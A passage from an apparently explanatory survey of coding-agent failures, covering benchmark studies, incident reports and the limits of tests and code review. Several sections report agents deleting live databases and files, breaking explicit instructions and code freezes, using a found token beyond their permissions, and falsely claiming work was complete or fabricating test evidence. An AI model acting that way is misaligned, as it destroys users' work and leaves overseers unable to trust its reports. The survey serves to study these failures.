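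In the `psql` task, one of the 24, the agent again planned to use command-line arguments, and the reviewer told it to use environment variables. The agent and the reviewer were the same model, so the model evidently had the knowledge that the agent seemed to lack. Some of the failures that researchers attribute to missing knowledge may be failures to use knowledge the model has.

### When is a run past saving?

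Zhao and colleagues call a run unrecoverable if the agent didn't recover, even though recovery may have been possible. For example, nothing obvious stopped the website agent from moving its files into the repository at step 23.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested this by restarting agents partway through failed runs. They took 47 failed runs by an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, on SWE-bench Verified. At points throughout each run, they restored the project to its state at that moment and let the agent continue from there at least eight times. The share of continuations that succeeded is an estimate of V_t, the chance of success after step t. The loss at step t is

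Δ_t = V_{t−1} − V_t

and the decisive step is the one with the largest loss. In one run, on a bug in the charting library Matplotlib, a file search at step 6 led the agent to the wrong part of the code. Before that step, 9 of 32 continuations succeeded. After it, none of 32 did.

The decisive step typically came 28% of the way through the run, which fits Zhao's medians of step 7 in a run of 27. In 35 of the 47 runs, it came no later than the agent's first edit. Of the decisive steps, 81% only read something and 6% changed a file. The agent tended to fail by settling on a wrong diagnosis, before it had written any wrong code.

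In all 47 runs, the chance of success also fell below 15% (with 95% confidence), typically six steps after the decisive step. A run can therefore become nearly hopeless for a particular agent, although a stronger agent or a person might still rescue it.

A single decisive error is a poor explanation for some runs. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success fell gradually over several steps, and no single step accounted for half of the loss. Rahman and colleagues also found no single turning point in about 43% of failed runs. Zhao and colleagues marked a decisive error in every failed run, so some of their labels must reduce a gradual decline to one step.

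Readers of a run also have trouble finding the step that mattered. Shen and colleagues asked four OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, to mark the first mistake in each run. The agent's chance of success didn't fall at about two-thirds of the steps they marked. A human annotator did little better, with no fall at five of the ten marked steps that the researchers tested. These readers were looking for the first mistake, not the decisive one, so the result doesn't refute Zhao's labels, but it is a reason to trust the overall timing more than the label on any particular run.

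Restarting a failing run can work better than continuing it. Shen and colleagues looked for the point in each run at which starting over with only the remaining steps was clearly more likely to succeed than continuing. When they restarted runs at that point, 39% succeeded, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing. However, finding the point took hundreds of continuations per run, which is impractical in ordinary work. The study also covers only two Qwen models and tasks that those models sometimes solved.

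### Failures in bug repair

Two studies of bug repair classify failures by the stage of work where they occur. Liu and colleagues examined 150 SWE-bench Verified problems that at least one of three tools, all using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had failed to fix. They found 25 types of failure across three stages: locating the faulty code, repairing it, and checking the repair.

The design of each tool affected where it failed. Agentless, one of the three tools, follows a fixed sequence of stages, and 51.3% of its failed problems involved looking in the wrong place. The other two were agents that could test and revise their work, and about half of their failed problems involved errors while doing so, such as making nearly the same edit repeatedly.

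In one localisation failure, a crash report for a mathematics library gave the line where the program tried to take the first item of an empty list. The agent patched that line, but the fault was in code in another file, which should never have passed on an empty list. In other cases the agent found the right code but only hid the symptom, for example by making the program ignore any error.

Liu and colleagues attribute about 65% of the failures to flawed reasoning, 25% to missing knowledge and 10% to problems with the environment. Zhao and colleagues report a similar split for terminal tasks, but their categories differ. For example, Liu and colleagues count endless repetition as flawed reasoning, while Zhao and colleagues treat it as occurring after the decisive error.

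The second study used newer models. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 attempt 100 SWE-bench Verified problems three times each. They labelled each of the 243 failures with its earliest main cause.

| Stage | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Planning and writing the fix | 37% |
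| Understanding the problem | 29% |
| Passing the final tests | 25% |
| Locating all the relevant code | 7% |
| Using tools | 2% |

The largest group includes many partial fixes. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 added an option for extra header rows to the code that writes a table, but not to the code that reads one, so the program crashed when it read its own output. Among the failures of understanding, each of the three models failed nine times because it followed a poor suggestion in the bug report or an old comment in the code. The third group includes 40 fixes, 16.5% of all failures, that looked correct to the researchers but broke an unstated rule in the tests.

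Tool failures were rare, but one closely resembled the website run. GPT-5 had found the right fix for a bug in the machine-learning library scikit-learn. It tried to apply the fix with a text-replacement command, but the pattern matched nothing, so the command left the code unchanged and reported no error. When the test still failed, GPT-5 treated the fix as wrong and switched to a worse one.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that finding the faulty code is no longer a main obstacle. That may be true only of well-known Python projects, which the models have probably seen in training. *BC-Bench* (2026) tested GitHub Copilot with the newer Claude Opus 4.6 on bugs in a specialised language for business software. In 47.7% of the 176 failures, Copilot edited the wrong file or the wrong part of a file.

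*Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found that agents that gather context before editing succeed more often, and that this difference is visible within the first ten steps. Gathering context may not be enough, however, since the agents in Shen's study usually went wrong while reading. Run length is a poor warning sign. Failed runs are often longer, but the relationship can reverse once researchers account for task difficulty.

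### Building whole applications

A bug report gives the agent a definite target, but people who build an application from scratch often describe what they want to see on the screen, and the agent has to work out the rest. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, built more than 15 applications this way with five tools, including Claude, Cursor and Replit, and sorted hundreds of failures into nine patterns.

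Some errors were visible at once, such as a calendar that appeared as a single column instead of a grid. Others involved the application's memory of what the user had done, its database, its links to outside services, or its security. The agents also duplicated code, and in larger projects they changed the wrong component or failed to update a related one.

Mistakes in business rules were harder to see. One shop was supposed to take 10% off any order over $40, but the agent's code took 10% off individual items priced over $40. A customer who bought three $20 items would pay $60 instead of $54. The code ran without errors, and a user who tested it with one $50 item would see the right price.

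The last pattern is poor error handling, which hides failures from the user. In one journal application, a button was supposed to summarise the day's entry. The agent had used a placeholder key for the outside service instead of asking for a real one, so every request failed. The application then displayed a stock sentence beginning "Today was a good day", which someone without programming experience could easily mistake for a real summary.

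DAPLab recorded only whether each pattern occurred in each tool, so its results don't show how often users would encounter each pattern. The tests date from November 2025.

### Newer models

The models in Zhao's study also date from 2025, and no combination of model and scaffold passed more than 45% of the tasks. Stronger agents avoid many of the same errors, so the mix of causes of failure has probably changed.

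*Multi-step SWE* (2026) offers some evidence on newer models. Its agents built on their own code over a series of stages, each with a time limit. Few failures came from running out of time. For six of the models, the median failed stage used 24% to 37% of the time allowed.

In 52% of the failed stages, the agent called the work complete in its final report and mentioned no failing check or missing requirement. The last column below is the product of the two before it and shows how often a user would receive failed work with such a report.

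| Model | Stages failed | Failures reported as complete | All stages that failed but were reported as complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43% | 26% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51% | 38% | 19% |
| Grok 4.7 | 86% | 82% | 71% |

These reports are false, but they don't necessarily contain fabricated evidence. False claims also occur outside benchmarks. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 reports from ordinary work.

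Agents in Multi-step SWE typically stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed. In a failed run on a task involving TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, Gemini 4 Argon tested its program only against OpenSSL, one existing implementation. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in another run of the task, where it built a much broader set of conformance tests from an available package and fixed the bugs they revealed.

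## What harm have coding agents done in ordinary use?

In ordinary use, a coding agent's mistake can delete someone's only copy of their work or take a company's service offline. The same mistake on a benchmark does no harm, because researchers discard the agent's container. Al Hasan and Biswas studied such mistakes as a matter of operational safety, which concerns unintended harm during everyday work, with no attacker or malicious request.

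In one reported case, a developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a development dataset of only 35 MB. The agent chose an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month, duplicated some other services and gave no warning about the price. Six months later, the developer received a bill of $2,400 for a setup that should have cost about $30.

### The 547 incidents

Al Hasan and Biswas began with 16,586 issues from 13 projects, including Claude Code. Issues are reports that users post on a project's public GitHub page. Three language models voted on which ones might describe a safety failure, leaving 789 for people to review. The reviewers removed setup errors, feature requests and ordinary bugs that caused no wider damage, and confirmed 547 incidents.

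They graded each incident from 1 to 5 and rated 326 (60%) as high or critical. The 176 high incidents were severe but recoverable with a lot of manual work. The 150 critical ones caused immediate, irreversible harm, though that category covers a wide range and includes the $2,400 bill.

Three-quarters of the incidents (411) left a system broken or working less well. Users lost data in 170 incidents and suffered a security breach in 101, such as passwords ending up in an outside service's logs. They lost money in 48. These groups overlap because one incident can have several consequences.

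Bug fixing and setup or configuration together accounted for more than 65% of the incidents. The severity was rated high or critical in 65.1% of the bug-fixing incidents and 68.4% of the setup incidents, compared with less than half of those in optimisation and documentation. The study's explanation is that an agent needs access to change things when it repairs a program or configures a server, but mostly reads when it writes documentation.

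### The leading types of failure

The study sorts failures into 33 types of risk, and one incident can belong to several. The most common type, with 221 incidents, is breaking an explicit constraint. In September 2025 a developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to patch a live service by adding new code without modifying any existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. It also added a library without checking that the library would run on that platform. The live system crashed, and the developer had to restore an earlier version in a hurry.

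Destructive operations, in which an agent deletes code or data without authorisation, account for 134 incidents. In one eight-hour session, an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code and wrote 555 lines that didn't work. The user estimated the damage at 23 days of development.

In 100 incidents, an agent exceeded its permissions. One agent left the folder its user had confined it to and changed files in a separate project.

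Another 89 incidents involve what Al Hasan and Biswas call contextual forgetting, in which an agent loses track of earlier instructions or of the current state of a project. One agent relied on a notes file that was eight days out of date, concluded that a working website's login system was broken, and proposed deleting and rebuilding the code. Reports of this type fell from 22 in September 2025 to five in January 2026. Al Hasan and Biswas suggest that models with longer contexts may be the reason, but the reports don't consistently record which model the user had.

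The causes are harder to establish than the damage, because public reports rarely include the agent's trajectory. The study attributes 244 incidents to the agent not giving the user's instructions enough priority, but this is a judgement based on what users wrote. It traced nine of 15 sampled incidents to the model and six to the scaffold.

### False reports to users

Agents also misreported their own work to users. The study labels 86 incidents as deception, which it defines as an unsupported claim to have done something. In 53 incidents, labelled fabrication, the agent also produced false evidence, such as an invented test log. Another 50 involved false assurance, where the agent confidently presented flawed or unchecked work as sound. One agent described code with 16 serious SQL injection flaws as ready for live use.

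The developer of the live service had the same problem. After the developer pointed out the forbidden change to the configuration file, the agent claimed to have reversed it and reported that a comparison with the old version showed no differences, but the change was still there.

Al Hasan and Biswas use "deception" to describe observable output, not a model's intent. This is a sensible limit, but they also write that agents "feign" completion and "mask" their failures. Those words imply intent, which an issue report can't establish. After a request to undo a change, a sentence saying that the change is undone is a likely continuation, whether or not the agent has undone it.

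The exact counts of false reports are uncertain. When the researchers coded agents' actions by task, they counted 60 fabrications in bug fixing alone, more than the 53 in their whole list of risk types. But Yang and colleagues also found false claims in reports from ordinary work, so the problem isn't limited to users upset enough to post an issue.

An agent's false report can do a user more harm than the original error. A user who believes a faulty change is gone, when it is still in place, may spend hours looking for another cause instead of removing the change.

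### What researchers have studied

Al Hasan and Biswas also searched 68,816 papers published in 22 leading venues between 2020 and 2025, and kept 185 that described how code models fail. The table compares the two collections.

| Type of risk | Incidents (of 547) | Papers (of 185) |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking an explicit constraint | 221 | 2 |
| Destructive operations | 134 | 0 |
| Exceeding permissions | 100 | 0 |
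| Contextual forgetting | 89 | 1 |
| Deception | 86 | 0 |
| Leaking secrets | 44 | 13 |
| Insecure code | 41 | 0 |
| Package hallucination | 1 | 6 |
| Copyright violation | 1 | 10 |

Destructive operations appear in 134 incidents and no papers, while package hallucination appears in one incident and six papers. Timing explains much of this mismatch. Early coding tools only suggested text and couldn't run commands that might, for example, delete a database, so researchers looked for faults in the text.

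The papers may still have chosen important problems, because posted issues can miss some of them. Few people would post an issue about an invented package name that the agent then corrected, and a user who installed malware under such a name might never notice. A problem with a count of zero in the table may also have been studied before. Insecure code has a count of zero, but earlier work on security flaws in generated code is extensive, according to the study.

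### Why the failure rate is unknown

The 547 incidents make up 3.3% of the issues. This is not a failure rate, because people post issues when they have a complaint or a request, and nobody counted the sessions in which an agent worked properly.

Without that count, even ranking tasks by their number of reports can mislead. Suppose that a million bug-fixing sessions lead to 100 reports, and 10,000 database migrations lead to ten. Bug fixing has ten times as many reports, although a migration is ten times as likely to lead to one. Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that they can't estimate the chance of failure for any task, but they also conclude that the risk of catastrophic failure "scales directly" with an agent's autonomy. Their data show where reported failures are concentrated, which is a weaker finding. Likewise, the large number of incidents involving Claude Code reflects its popularity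 and its busy issue page, and doesn't mean it is less safe than its competitors.

Reporting is also selective. A user is more likely to write about a deleted project than about a clumsy comment, so severe incidents are probably overrepresented in the reports. Companies often deal with their own failures privately. Harm that nobody has noticed isn't reported at all, and it can stay unnoticed for months, as the $2,400 bill did for half a year.

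There is also no human baseline for comparison, though people make similar mistakes. In 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts code, deleted the live database's files while believing he was working on a different server, and several of the company's backup methods turned out not to work. Incident reports can't show whether agents make such mistakes more or less often than people.

Individual cases are better evidence of how a disaster happens. In three well-known cases, the model made an error, but the amount of damage depended on its permissions and the state of the backups.

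### Replit's deleted database, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, spent nine days building an application with the agent of Replit, a company that lets people create and run software in a browser. According to Fortune (2025), the project was under a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent changes to live systems. The agent still ran commands that wiped a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

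It then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, would not work. That was wrong, and the data was recovered. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. Fortune credits Lemkin with the recovery, while a *Fast Company* article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit.

The model made two errors here, the deletion and the false statement about the rollback. When questioned, the agent generated the explanation that it had "panicked" after database queries came back empty. Many news reports repeated this explanation, but it is weak evidence of what caused the deletion.

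Replit was responsible for the agent's permissions. The freeze evidently didn't block the agent's commands, and an agent used for development could write to the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it should never have been possible. SFist (2025) reports that he offered Lemkin a refund and announced that Replit would separate development databases from live ones.

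The data was recoverable all along, but the false report made the loss look permanent, and a less persistent user might have given up. Lemkin later told Fortune that, with what he had since learned, he would have challenged the agent's statements instead of relying on them.

### The PocketOS database, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, its founder, Jer Crane, wrote that a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had used a single command to delete the company's live database and the backups attached to it. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026, ABC News) reported that the deletion took about nine seconds and that Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views.

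The agent had been doing a routine task in staging, a test version of the system, when the login credentials didn't match. It looked for a way around the problem and found a token (a stored key that authorises commands) for Railway, the company that hosted the database. It used the token to delete a volume, the storage that holds a database's files.

Both companies agree that nobody had asked for a deletion, but the reason for it is less certain. When Crane asked the agent about it, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advised caution because some details came from the chatbot itself. If the reply is accurate, the agent acted on a false premise, the most common trigger that Zhao and colleagues found in failed benchmark runs.

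Crane blamed Railway for carrying out the command without asking for confirmation, while Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" had used a token with full permissions. In Railway's fuller response, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab accepts part of the criticism. The token gave access to everything in the account, the widest of Railway's four levels of access, and Abdelwahab admits that the setup process didn't make the right choice obvious.

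Railway also gave customers 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume through its website, but deletions through the API took effect at once. In *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee explained this difference to another customer, who had lost a volume on April 13, and pointed to the API documentation. The rule was documented, but it gave less protection to users of the API, which agents were most likely to use. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API.

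The loss looked far worse than it was because the backups seemed to be missing. PocketOS's own backups were attached to the volume, and its newest copy elsewhere was three months old, according to Crane. But Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. Abdelwahab explains that after the deletion, the customer's interface showed the backups as unavailable, although the data still existed. Cooper's team restored everything within 30 minutes of his contact with Crane.

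The case is therefore a poor example of permanent data loss, though people often cite it as one. It did disrupt a small company and its customers for about 30 hours, and the recovery depended on copies that PocketOS didn't control. Crane told Leib that he would still use AI every day, but that he had thought he was protected.

### The 48,000 deleted files, September 2026

A developer asked Claude Code to repair software that analyses historical stock option prices. The developer told it to copy the relevant files, fix and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the first 10 of the 11 tasks went well.

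The last task was to rebuild the test copy, which the developer called a mirror. *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. The existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old mirror first. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but point to another location on the disk. These pointed to the live project, and the agent's script followed them and deleted the files it found there.

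It removed 55,550 files in 103 seconds, more than 500 a second, so nobody could have read a warning and stopped it in time. Of these files, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror, and the developer identified the other 48,218 as live project files.

The model ran a deletion script without checking whether any folder led outside the mirror. Experienced programmers make this mistake too, because a junction is easy to overlook. Unlike Replit's agent, this one reported the damage promptly and accurately. It told the developer to stop and read because it had broken something, but the script had already finished.

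The instruction to leave the originals alone was only text in the agent's context. The script had access to the live files, and nothing on the computer enforced the instruction. Claude Code has a built-in sandbox that restricts which files commands can access, but Antipov notes that it doesn't run on Windows without an additional Linux layer.

The backups failed because they were in the same place as the project. Git keeps a project's history in a folder inside the project, and the script damaged that folder too. Git could still list thousands of file names, but the contents it needed to restore the files were gone. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that other programmers criticised the developer for having no up-to-date copy on another server.

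This case has weaker support than the other two. All the details come from the developer's own Reddit post, which TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* describes as now deleted, and nobody has independently confirmed the number of files. The mechanism is plausible and the counts from the script's log are consistent, but no company has given its own account, as Replit and Railway did.

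### Other reports of lost files

As in the September case, agents from several companies have had a reason to delete something and deleted the wrong thing. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user asked OpenAI's Codex to remove unnecessary files from a project folder and reported losing about 700 GB from the rest of the drive. A user of Google's Antigravity described a similar loss in *CRITICAL BUG* and blamed how the agent had interpreted a folder's path. Both are unconfirmed forum posts.

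Such reports have continued with newer models. In August 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's home directory, the folder that holds all of a user's files, for a temporary backup and deleted it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*. That month, Claude also deleted a 700 GB home directory while a developer was testing safeguards against deletion. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* suggests that an automatic switch to the older Claude Opus 4.8 may have contributed.

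Programmers are no longer the only people affected. On November 4, 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes. Cross (2026) explains in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* that Baude recovered the files only because Dropbox, his online storage service, had kept earlier versions where Claude couldn't reach them.

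## Can testing and code review catch these failures?

Baude got his lecture notes back without anyone having to find out why Claude had deleted them. His case illustrates the strongest argument against studying model behaviour as a special subject. Programmers deleted databases, misread requests and left security holes long before they had language models, so software engineering already assumes that authors make mistakes, and its safeguards check the work regardless of who wrote it. Teams that use agents could apply the same safeguards, more strictly if agents make more mistakes than people.

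Some of the worst incidents support this view. A token with narrower permissions would have prevented the PocketOS deletion, and an up-to-date copy on another machine would have saved the 48,000 files. But the argument holds only if the safeguards catch most serious failures and people have time to use them at the rate agents produce code.

### What each safeguard catches

Static analysis scans code automatically without running it. In a staged release, a company gives a new version to a small share of users first and withdraws it if errors rise.

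| Safeguard | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Crashes, invented functions and broken features, if a test covers them | Attacks and unusual cases that nobody tested, and code written only for the tested cases |
| Static analysis | Undefined names and known dangerous patterns | Missing rules, such as who may read a file, and wrong business logic |
| Code review | Misread requests and poor design | Errors in code that looks right, and commands the agent has already run |
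| Staged release | Crashes and slowdowns in real use | Quiet errors, such as a wrong discount, and commands run directly on a live system |
| Backups | Lost or damaged data, if the agent can't reach the copy | Leaked passwords and unexpected bills |

Agents often write the tests as well as the code. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, 2026) examined 86,156 changes to test files in agents' pull requests and found that 80.2% contained only weak explicit checks or none. A test that calls `days_between` but never compares the result with the correct answer will detect a crash but not a wrong number. The 80.2% may exaggerate the problem, because Banik classified each change by its form, and a change to a test's set-up code may not need a check.

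*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 fixes that agents had written to make software faster and maintainers had merged. Nine either brought no significant gain on the main workload or slowed it down. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the fix also passed on the old code. This is normal for tests of behaviour, because a speed-up should leave behaviour unchanged, but such tests give no evidence that the program became faster.

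People also write weak tests. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored* (2026) compared tests by the share of small, deliberately introduced faults they detected. The tests Claude wrote for the open-source projects Quay and AWX did no worse than the human-written ones.

Static analysis helps only if a project runs it and somebody acts on the results. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) studied pull requests in which AI agents tried to tidy up Python code. Maintainers merged 73.5% of them. Many of the merged changes introduced new warnings from the static analyser Pylint, though they often removed old ones as well. Maintainers also merged some changes that triggered new security warnings, with no visible discussion of the warnings.

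### How much people have to review

A human reviewer, unlike a scanner, can compare a change with what the user wanted. But reviewers' time is limited, and agents have increased the demand for it. According to the podcast AI & I, which interviewed GitHub's chief operating officer, agents created 17 million pull requests on GitHub in March 2026. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had set out to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, the number had reached 2.09 times its earlier level.

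*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 239 practitioners, 77.8% of whom said they had more pull requests to review since agents' contributions became common in their projects. The researchers recruited partly from projects known to receive such contributions, so the share may be lower elsewhere.

Faros AI's *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) uses two years of records from 22,000 developers to compare each organisation's periods of lowest and highest AI use. In the periods of highest use, the median time a pull request spent in review was 441.5% longer, and 31.3% more pull requests were merged without any review. Faros sells software for analysing developers' work, and other changes between the two periods may have contributed to these increases. The records can also make a reviewed change look unreviewed, because some developers now review changes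 inside a conversation with the agent, which leaves no comments on the pull request (Treude and Baltes, *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*, 2026).

### Do reviewers find the errors?

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people check a coding agent's work. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short tasks with the agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect that the supplied checks didn't detect. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

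Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the other 43 cases, they still rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the supplied checks, but in only 35 did they produce evidence that could expose the defect. One task was to keep a running total of a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example in the instructions might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero. In five cases, participants had such evidence but didn't recognise what it meant.

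Skill and practice seemed to help. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, though these groups had only seven and six people. After participants saw their results for the first three tasks, the overall success rate rose from 28% to 51%. The tasks were short and artificial, and success rates ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so the 39% is not a general estimate of how many errors reviewers catch.

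Developers don't seem to review code less carefully when they think an AI wrote it. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed human-written code, some of which the researchers had labelled as AI-generated. Participants spent longer looking at the labelled parts, up to 60% longer for complex code, and read them about as thoroughly as the rest. The study didn't measure how many faults participants found. *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026) also found that developers treated AI suggestions as drafts they needed to verify.

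These results are consistent with the misses in Dissanayake's experiment. The participants examined the code, but many put too much trust in checks that couldn't have exposed the defect.

Spinellis argues in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that reviewers can often catch a colleague's mistake by thinking about the problem differently, whereas a model's code looks plausible even when it's wrong. The worry is reasonable, but neither experiment compared real AI code with human code, so they can't show whether reviewers miss more errors in AI code.

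### What happens to agents' pull requests

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid et al., 2026) analysed 33,596 pull requests that five agents had submitted to public GitHub projects. Maintainers merged 71.5% of them. The rate was highest for documentation (84%) and automatic build and test settings (79%), lower for bug fixes (64%), and lowest for performance improvements (55%).

OpenAI's Codex accounts for most of the total. Maintainers merged 82.6% of its pull requests but only 51% of those from the other four agents combined. Codex didn't necessarily write better code, because users may have discarded poor work before opening a pull request. Merge rates also change. GitHub Copilot had the lowest, at 43.0%, but the tracking site Amplifying reports 68.4% for a recent eight-week period, using a different sample.

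The researchers then read a sample of 600 pull requests that maintainers had not merged.

| Main reason | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| Closed without meaningful human attention | 228 |
| Duplicated another pull request | 142 |
| Failed automatic builds or tests | 99 |
| Incorrect or incomplete code | 34 |
| Unwanted feature | 24 |
| Other reasons | 35 |
| No longer accessible | 38 |

Only 34 of the 600 failed mainly because reviewers found the code wrong or incomplete. Automatic checks stopped almost three times as many, and most of the others failed for reasons unrelated to code quality. The rejection rate is therefore a poor measure of how often agents make mistakes. A merge is also weak evidence that the code is correct, as the nine failed performance fixes show.

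### Would maintainers merge code that passes the tests?

METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 patches written by AI and 47 written by people. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. The projects had merged the 47 human patches years earlier.

Maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, a model with a 34% acceptance rate would have an adjusted rate of 50%. Even after this correction, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the benchmark's tests. On average, the models' benchmark scores were 24 percentage points higher than their adjusted merge rates.

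Some rejections were about style or the project's standards. In other cases, the patch had passed the tests, but the maintainers judged that it broke other code or didn't fix the reported problem.

METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work after a first review. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may do better. The 68% acceptance rate also means that maintainers turned down nearly a third of the changes their own projects had accepted, so the outcome of a review depends partly on who does it.

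### Can another model do the reviewing?

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that people can't keep up with reviewing agents' code and will end up approving whatever looks correct. It proposes that an independent agent review the code, and that people step in only when that agent is uncertain or the change is risky.

Current AI reviewers miss a lot. In *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol review 339 programs that had 882 known concerns between them. When the reviewer received only the code change and the project, it found 23.0% of the concerns. It found 25.9% with the full trajectory of the agent that wrote the code, and 30.4% with an organised summary linked to the evidence. A language model compiled the list of concerns by comparing each program with a reference solution, so some of them may be unimportant. The list may also omit valid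 concerns.

In one case, the reviewer found a bug by testing a claim in the agent's trajectory. The agent was extending cattrs, a Python library that converts raw data into structured objects, and wrote that its new code would still use developers' custom conversion functions. The reviewer tried a custom function that always returns 999, but the new code ignored it and returned 1.

An AI reviewer doesn't necessarily save people work either. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that after projects adopted GitHub Copilot's reviewer, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests and 14% more comments on each.

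### What surveys of outages measure

Two surveys seem to confirm that faulty code gets past these safeguards and reaches users, but companies that sell tools for dealing with faulty code commissioned both. Undo, which sells debugging software, surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies with complex, critical software. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 81% said that in the past six months their organisation had had an incident or outage linked to its use of AI coding tools. Qodo, which sells code-review tools, commissioned a survey of 500 American engineers and engineering leaders. *Developers Trust AI Code. They Also Don't Trust It. Both Are True* (CoderLegion) reports that 89% of their organisations had had at least one AI-related incident.

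Both surveys asked whether at least one such incident had happened in the period or organisation concerned, and a large company can hardly avoid having one. If a company releases 1,000 changes a month and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an incident, the chance of at least one incident in six months is more than 99%. The same question about human-written code might well have produced a similar figure. The answers also depend on what each respondent counted as "linked" to AI.

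Faros AI counted incidents instead of asking about them, which is a better method, but its results are hard to interpret. It reports that high AI use came with 57.9% more incidents a month and 242.7% more incidents per pull request. Since developers' output also rose, incidents per pull request should have grown less than incidents per month. The two figures presumably come from different groups of organisations or different ways of averaging.

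### What if the specification were complete?

Checks are most reliable when a program has a complete formal specification, a mathematical statement of what it must do for every possible input. A proof checker can then verify each step of a proof that the code meets the specification. Such a proof covers every input, while tests try only a few, and it is equally valid whether a person or a model wrote the code.

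The specification for a sorting program must require the output to be in order and to contain exactly the same items as the input. GenProg's empty list passed because the test checked only the order. A formal specification that left out the second requirement would accept the same program, however rigorous the proof.

Most software has no complete specification, partly because writing one and proving that the code meets it takes so much work. In a well-known success from 2009, the core of the seL4 operating system needed about 200,000 lines of proof for roughly 9,000 lines of C code. Language models can reduce the work of writing proofs, but somebody still has to decide what the program should do. For example, a shop has to decide whether "10% off orders over $40" includes the delivery charge, and what happens if the customer returns one item and the order falls to $35. It may not decide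 until a customer complains, and it may change the rule a month later.

Without a specification, a reviewer may have no way to recognise an error. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on short functions, each with one planted bug. Detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how much the code revealed about its purpose. One function used the wrong method to estimate a rate between two known values. In all five runs, the reviewer raised a different issue and declared the function correct.

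A partial specification can still be useful. The team with the document importer could specify and prove only that the importer never writes a file outside the `imports` folder. But a proof about a program doesn't restrict what the agent does while writing it, so an agent could produce a verified importer and still delete the company's database in the process.

### The argument for studying behaviour

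Since no safeguard catches everything, the case for studying models directly rests on four claims about how agents differ from human programmers.

The first difficulty for testing and review is scale. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) examined a million public code repositories and found that the share of pull requests naming an agent as co-author rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026. These figures exclude pull requests in which an agent's work went uncredited. The growth is well established, but if agents failed in the same ways as people, the extra code would only require more of the same checking.

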